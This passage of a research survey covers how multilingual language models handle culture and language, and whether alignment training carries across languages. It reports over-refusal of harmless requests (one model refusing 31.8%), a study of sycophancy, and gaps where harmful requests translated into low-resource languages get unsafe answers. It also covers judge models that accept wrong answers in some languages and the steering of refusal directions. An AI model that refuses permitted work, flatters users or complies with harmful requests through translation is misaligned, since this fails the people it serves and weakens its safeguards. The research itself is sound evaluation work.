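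The average score on English BLEnD questions about 16 countries and regions rose from 53.6% to 58.9%. It reached only 55.9% when the researchers picked the teaching answer at random, so consistency helped identify the language in which the model answered more accurately. In the local languages the average barely moved, from 45.7% to 45.9%. Scores on Spanish questions about Spain rose by nine points, while scores in Hausa, Assamese, Sundanese and Amharic each fell by between two and four. Soegeng and colleagues attribute the losses to the lack of training examples in such languages. Accuracy on Global MMLU fell by 1.4 points.

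These questions normally name the country, so the right answer is the same in every language. The gain in English is therefore a transfer of facts about culture, and doesn't show that a model can localise its answers when the question doesn't name a country.

Resck and colleagues use agreement between languages to make a model's answers depend less on the language of the prompt. Their example is a user who says they are British, asks about literature, and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. The language should make no difference here, because the user has given their nationality. For each question, they found the answer that the model gave in the most languages out of eight, and trained it to give that answer in all eight. Agreement between languages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, rose from 0.31 to 0.41 in the least consistent of three models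 and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the most consistent.

The loss of cultural knowledge depended on the model. On BLEnD questions that named a country, accuracy changed by −2.4 to +0.3 points in Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 27B, but fell by 5.5 to 7.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama also followed a stated nationality less often, 43% of the time compared with 50% before. A softer version of the training, which did not require a single winning answer, recovered most of both losses. This is evidence that the same gain in consistency does not always reduce cultural knowledge by the same amount.

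But the training questions named neither a country nor a nationality, so the model learned to ignore the language even when it was the only clue, the behaviour that the p/2 bound penalises. Resck and colleagues acknowledge that adapting to the language is often right in such cases, and recommend their method only where a user's stated identity settles which culture applies.

### Is alignment to blame?

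Models favour American answers even without special alignment training. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages. The questions named no place, such as when the tax year ends. In languages other than English, 50% of replies gave the American answer. If every reply had given the local answer, about 26% would have matched the American one, because the two sometimes coincide.

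Most of the excess American answers did not replace local ones. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave the right local answer and unnecessarily added the American one. In 8.7%, it chose the American-style answer from several that were valid somewhere the language is spoken, such as 911 for a question in Spanish. It gave the American answer instead of any local one in only 6.5% of replies.

After being trained to follow instructions, models had a stronger American bias but spread their other answers more evenly among the countries that share a language. They also listed more answers per question, and the models whose listing increased most tended to have the largest increase in American bias. A model that lists several answers can escape the p/2 bound, which assumes a single answer, but only if the list includes the one the user needs.

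The training data may provide another explanation. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million training examples as culturally marked or not. The culturally marked share was 65% in a sample of pretraining text, 12% in a set of instructions and under 1% in a set of reasoning problems. Later training could therefore weaken cultural knowledge by rarely using it. The comparison exaggerates the decline somewhat, because the labels covered whole documents in pretraining but only the prompts in later stages. The decline isn't inevitable, since 68% of examples were culturally marked in a set of instructions that volunteers wrote in many languages.

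Missing data cannot explain everything, because steering can bring out knowledge that a model does not normally use. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* that when prompts gave no cultural cue, about 60% of replies most resembled the model's representation of the United States or the United Kingdom. They then strengthened internal features associated with a chosen country. Automatic judges compared Gemma 2 9B's steered replies with its replies to a prompt that named the country. They found the steered replies more faithful to that country in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%.

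The 2026 results suggest that making a model's representations of different languages more similar can suppress local answers, but so can ordinary instruction training, and much of the local knowledge survives. They don't show that a model must lose local answers as its representations become more similar.

### Language is a poor guide to place

Many researchers object to using language as a stand-in for culture. Mor-Lan and colleagues point out that French is an official language of 29 countries, and argue that models should handle location separately from language. For example, Han and colleagues' scoring counted only Spain's answers as right in Spanish and only Algeria's in Arabic, so a good answer for Mexico or Egypt could be marked wrong. Spanish and Arabic had the lowest BLEnD scores of the six languages before any alignment.

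An example shows how much language can help. Suppose all of a model's users ask for the emergency number. Half ask in English from the United States, where it is 911, 40% ask in Spanish from Spain, and 10% ask in Spanish from Mexico, where it is also 911.

| What the model uses | Best answer | Users given the wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 911 for everyone | 40% |
| Language | 911 in English, 112 in Spanish | 10% |
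| Country | 911 or 112, as appropriate | 0% |

If the Spanish speakers were split equally between Spain and Mexico, knowing the language would not help. The best single answer in Spanish would give half of them the wrong number, just as telling everyone 911 would.

A question's language is an unreliable guide to the user's circumstances, but the usual reply is that it may be all the model has. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) makes both points. A medical question in Spanish could come from Madrid, rural Oaxaca or Buenos Aires, but people often leave out their country, health system and beliefs, and the model can always see what language they wrote in.

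They also asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should be the same in every language or reflect the culture associated with the language. At least 75% of anthropologists in each country favoured adaptation. Medical professionals were divided, with 57% favouring it in the United States, 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. Language technology researchers were also divided. But neither of the two main options was to adapt answers to the patient's country regardless of language, which would address much of the objection to uniform answers. Bui and colleagues note that nobody has tested which approach leads to better patient outcomes.

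### Keeping the language without separating the knowledge

The bound and the experiments favour a model that shares knowledge across languages but can still use the language of the question to choose an answer. If the user states a country or identity, that should take priority over the language. Otherwise, the language can narrow the possible answers. If those still differ in ways that matter, the model can list the likely ones or ask where the user is.

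It is not yet clear how cleanly current models could separate culture from language. *Language over Content* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's internal processing was more alike for questions about different countries in one language than for questions about one country in different languages. But *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found many neurons that respond to a culture but not specifically to its language, and showed that researchers can adjust them selectively.

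Developers can also label pretraining text by location. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on English news with each article's web address, country and continent at the top. They then posed each question twice, changing only the country in the prompt, and checked whether the model's preference shifted towards the right answer for each country. The three-billion-parameter model did this for 24.1% of question pairs, compared with 21.4% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. Without a location in the prompt, the rate was necessarily zero because the two prompts were identical.

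Most of the benefit therefore came from including the location in the prompt, and training with labels added a little more. The labelled model also predicted text from every continent better than the unlabelled one, so a single model could adapt to different regions without separate parameters for each. But when Mukherjee and colleagues left a continent out of the training data, predictions for that continent got worse even if the labels named it.

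## Does training a behaviour in one language change it in others?

Developers train models to be polite, to refuse dangerous requests and to reason carefully, mostly with English examples. Whether this training also works in Korean or Swahili matters in practice, and it tests whether the model shares representations across languages. If a model encodes insults in the same form in every language, and training changes how the model uses that form, insults should become rarer in all of them. A failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because the languages may not be aligned for that behaviour, the model may understand one of them poorly, or the training may have changed parts of the network used only for English.

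### Fewer insults in 17 languages

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models to prefer harmless continuations over toxic ones, using about 24,600 English prompts with one of each. They then had the models continue provocative text in 17 languages, 25 times per prompt. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. They trained less than 2% of the parameters in the larger models, which may explain the smaller drop.

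A classifier trained on English comments helped identify 36 neurons, out of 196,608 in mGPT, that promote toxic words. Some of these neurons promoted words for the same idea in several languages. Turning down all 36 cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, with no further training. After preference training in English, the neurons were less active in every language. This is good evidence that the English training worked through parts of the network that the languages share.

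Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Across languages, the size of the reduction correlated at 0.73 with how often mGPT's vectors matched a sentence to its correct English translation. But the languages that improved least also had the least pretraining text, so poor comprehension would predict much the same ranking as poor alignment with English. The automatic toxicity scorer supports only widely used languages, so the experiment could not test rare ones.

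### Judging answers in another language

Preference training needs judgements about which answer is better, and these are scarce outside English. A reward model learns to predict these judgements and scores answers. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on preferences in one language and used them to train language models in others. People preferred the resulting models to those without preference training in up to about 70% of comparisons. Sometimes a reward model from another language worked better than one from the same language. In *CroCo* (2026), a reward model trained on English preferences ranked answers usefully within most other languages. Models trained on its rankings beat the original models in 28 of 30 comparisons of open-ended writing.

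Ranking answers within one language is easier than comparing scores between languages. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of an answer's coordinates, w · z. If another language shifts every vector by s, as in the shifted layout of cats and dogs, every score changes by the same amount, w · s. The answers keep their ranking, but a fixed pass mark can accept different ones. If two English answers score 2 and −1 and the pass mark is 0, only the first passes. If the shift adds 1.5, their translations score 3.5 and 0.5, and both pass.

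*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compares professional translations of the same answers in 23 languages and finds that reward models and model judges tend to give higher scores in languages with less text. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) tests Jev, a model that checks other models' answers. In low-resource languages, Jev's verdict changed from right in English to wrong for 10.5% of answers, and from wrong to right for only 1.4%. In most of the new errors, Jev accepted a wrong answer, which is consistent with an upward shift in scores. Errors of this kind added 8.25 percentage points to Jev's error rate, but only 1.03 to that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1. A Qwen model mostly made the opposite mistake and rejected right answers, so the direction of the shift depends on the judge.

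Training a judge model on more languages may help it in languages it wasn't trained on. In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained one on 72 languages, and human annotators preferred its reasoning even in very low-resource languages outside that set.

### Reinforcement learning on puzzles

*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) trained nine models on logic and arithmetic puzzles in one language at a time, for 11 languages. A program checked the answers and rewarded correct ones, with a bonus for reasoning in English. The table gives the average gain in percentage points on new puzzles of the same kinds.

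| Trained in | Tested in English | French | Italian | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 21.8 | 22.1 | 17.3 |
| Spanish | 24.0 | 24.6 | 25.8 | 18.6 |
| Telugu | 20.8 | 20.8 | 21.4 | 20.5 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 19.3 | 20.0 | 32.2 |

Most of the gain from training in one language carries over to others. Training in Spanish helped French almost as much as training in French did (25.6 points). The exception is Swahili, which gained far more from training in Swahili than from training in any other language.

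The gains don't depend heavily on reasoning in English. When Dobler and colleagues instead rewarded models for reasoning in the language of the puzzle, average scores in the trained languages were only 1.3 to 4.1 points lower, depending on the model.

Training a model in one language can also make it worse in others. Training some Qwen 3 models in Swahili or Telugu made them much worse at puzzles with English content that they hadn't been trained on, though not when the question was in the training language. On hard mathematics, Qwen 3 4B lost an average of 15.7 points in the language it trained in and 20.7 points in the others. Training on English puzzles mostly prevented such losses. Dobler and colleagues ran each set-up only once, so some results may be due to chance.

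### Is refusal the same inside every language?

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's average vectors for harmful and harmless requests in each of 14 languages. The difference between the two averages gives a "refusal direction", and these directions were roughly parallel across languages. Strengthening the direction found in English, German or Thai made three models refuse harmful requests more often in nearly every language. The effect was weaker in Yoruba, where the models seldom refused even before the change.

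If the direction is shared, something else must explain why refusal rates differ between languages. Wang and colleagues point out that the models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. But their measure of separation does not explain the refusal rate in Yoruba. In Llama 3.1 8B, separation was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), although the model refuses far more reliably in German.

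In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the analysis on one Qwen model with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The results for Belarusian were much like those for English. The directions found in Bashkir and Tajik, where the model rarely refused, had little effect in any language, including their own. But strengthening the English direction cut compliance with harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik by about half. The model can therefore refuse in these two languages, but harmful requests in them usually don't trigger a refusal.

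The result doesn't show that the model recognises harm in these languages, because a strong enough push may make a model refuse harmless requests too. The Bashkir and Tajik directions also resembled the English one most closely at layers other than the one Ivanova used, so a direction taken from a single layer may miss part of the signal.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also finds that harmful requests in low-resource languages are only weakly connected to the patterns that represent harm in English. Literal translations and versions adapted to the local culture resembled each other closely, so unfamiliar local references are not the main cause of the weak connection. The evidence is correlational.

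### The remaining safety gap

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models on 200 harmful requests in 60 languages. They also measured how often each model refused similar but harmless requests.

| Model | Unsafe answers, original English | Unsafe answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
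| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

The gap is now close to zero in some models, but a model's rate of unsafe answers in English is a poor predictor of its rate after translation. Olmo and GPT-OSS gave no unsafe answers in English, yet Olmo gave many after translation. GPT-OSS's low rate may be partly due to refusing too much, though the last column probably overstates this, because human raters agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked.

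Model size seems to matter too. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) finds that refusal training does not reliably transfer from English across 12 European languages. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model stayed safe across languages, while smaller models did worse, especially in languages with little text. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier estimate that training on human preferences cuts harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones.

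Safety training can also make a model less useful. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares models with and without such training, in English and five other languages. A judge read their replies to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In most of the other languages, it preferred the reply from the model without safety training more often than in English. The training also gave less protection in many of these languages. Safety training therefore changes behaviour outside English, but the trained models are less accurate there at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

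### Removing facts in one language

Developers sometimes need a model to forget something, such as personal data. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (January 2026) tests whether deleting facts in one language deletes them in others. The researchers translated questions about fictional authors into several languages and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters. They counted the facts as forgotten if a statistical test gave a p-value above 0.1, meaning the test could not distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that never learned the facts.

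The table shows Llama 3's results after the most successful method, which finds and removes the directions in the model's weights that hold the facts.

| Facts removed in | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi | Hindi, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.249 | 0.040 | 0.174 |
| Spanish | 0.182 | 0.271 | 0.193 | under 0.001 | 0.035 |
| Italian | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.284 | under 0.001 | 0.014 |
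| Hindi | 0.002 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.154 | 0.090 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 0.112 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.187 |

Removing the facts in English, Spanish or Italian removed them in all three, but they could still be retrieved in Hindi. Removing them in Hindi likewise left them retrievable in the European languages. Script explains part of this, since removal in English carried over to Hindi written in Latin letters. However, the cut-off is arbitrary, and 0.090 and 0.112 are nearly the same result.

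Removal in English also made the model worse in Hindi without making it forget. Llama 3's general performance score fell by 31% in Hindi, compared with 3% in English.

The other six methods did not remove the Spanish facts when the researchers applied them in English. This is weak evidence about transfer between languages, because all six also missed the threshold in English. The most informative case is FLAT, which came close to the threshold in English (0.084) but barely affected the Spanish facts.

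As described earlier, the researchers could erase the facts in every language by deleting a component of the weights that all the languages share. The facts may have survived in Hindi after removal in English because they depend more on a component specific to Hindi, or because English examples alone give a poor estimate of the shared component. Results from Llama 4 give some support to the second explanation. Removing the facts in English alone gave a score of 0.085 in Hindi, while removing them in all the other versions at once gave 0.123.

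### From an English adapter to a Bengali one

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that engineers train for a task while leaving the original model unchanged. Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, trained one adapter on 5,000 English examples of a task and another on 5,000 examples in a target language. They then mixed the two sets of parameters,

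θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ(English) + α · θ(target),

and tested each mixture in the target language as α went from 0 to 1. If performance never dips along the way, the two adapters have linear mode connectivity, which means that a straight path of good solutions joins them. Lee and colleagues also required the English adapter to match the target-language one, since otherwise the skill has not fully transferred.

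The barrier measures the worst dip. If M(α) is the accuracy of a mixture, then

B = max over α of [(1 − α) · M(0) + α · M(1) − M(α)].

For example, if the two adapters score 50% and 60%, we would expect an equal mixture of them to score 55%. If it scores 45%, and no other mixture falls further below its expected score, the barrier is 0.10.

In three models with eight or nine billion parameters, nearly all pairs of adapters were connected for judging whether one sentence implies another and for answering questions about a passage. For school mathematics, most pairs were not connected, and the average barrier was 0.102. However, the mathematics result covers only four of 27 combinations of model and language, all in Bengali, Swahili or Thai. The other 23 had no good adapter to compare, because training on the target language made the model worse than having no adapter. A smaller Qwen model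 showed the same difference between tasks when the mathematics test covered eight languages, so the choice of languages is less likely to be the cause.

Lee and colleagues then retrained one third of the English adapter's layers on 500 mathematics problems in the target language. Retraining the early or middle third connected most pairs, while the final third helped least. They also tried cheaper data with no target-language problems.

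| Further training of the English adapter | Average accuracy | Average barrier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 0.102 |
| Early layers, on ordinary target-language text | 45.6% | 0.086 |
| Middle layers, on English problems | 47.8% | 0.084 |
| Both | 45.8% | 0.084 |

They conclude that the middle layers matter most and that English data can improve them for use in other languages. The accuracy figures only weakly support this. The one-point gain is ten more correct answers out of 1,000, and all of it comes from one model's improvement in Bengali, from 48.8% to 57.2%. Accuracy fell slightly in the other three cases. A lower barrier also does not guarantee better transfer. In the smaller Qwen model, training the early layers on ordinary text halved the barrier but cut accuracy from 36.7% to 27.6%.

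### Why is transfer partial?

How much weak comprehension contributes to the measured safety gap depends partly on what researchers count as a safety failure. Ivanova counted every reply other than a refusal, including confused replies. Neuwinger and colleagues counted only unsafe answers. A model that gives a relevant and harmful answer must have understood most of the request, so a general failure to understand cannot explain such answers. The model might still have missed the detail that makes the request harmful.

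*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026), which studies how readily models agree with users, compares the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers instead of having it write its own. Differences between languages therefore can't be explained by poor writing, though they could still come from poor comprehension. A stricter test would use only requests that the model can translate correctly into English. If the model still refused these less often in the original language than in English, weak comprehension would be an unlikely cause.

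For refusal, the evidence better supports incomplete alignment. Strengthening the English refusal direction increases refusals at least somewhat in languages where the model rarely refuses, so the languages seem to share the later steps that produce a refusal. If so, the fault lies earlier, in how the model encodes the request.

To find out whether training acted on language-specific parts, researchers have to change those parts separately. The unlearning study did this, and deleting one language's component mostly affected that language. In Li and colleagues' study, by contrast, English training changed neurons shared across languages, and toxicity fell in all 17 languages. For mathematics, retraining the final layers helped least, which is evidence against the idea that the English adapter fails mainly because it learned to answer in English.

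Training in Swahili raised scores on the Swahili puzzles by 12 points more than training in Telugu did. The difference could mean either that the model learned to read Swahili better or that it stored some of the skill separately for that language. Testing whether the same training also improves Swahili reading comprehension on unrelated subjects would help distinguish these explanations.
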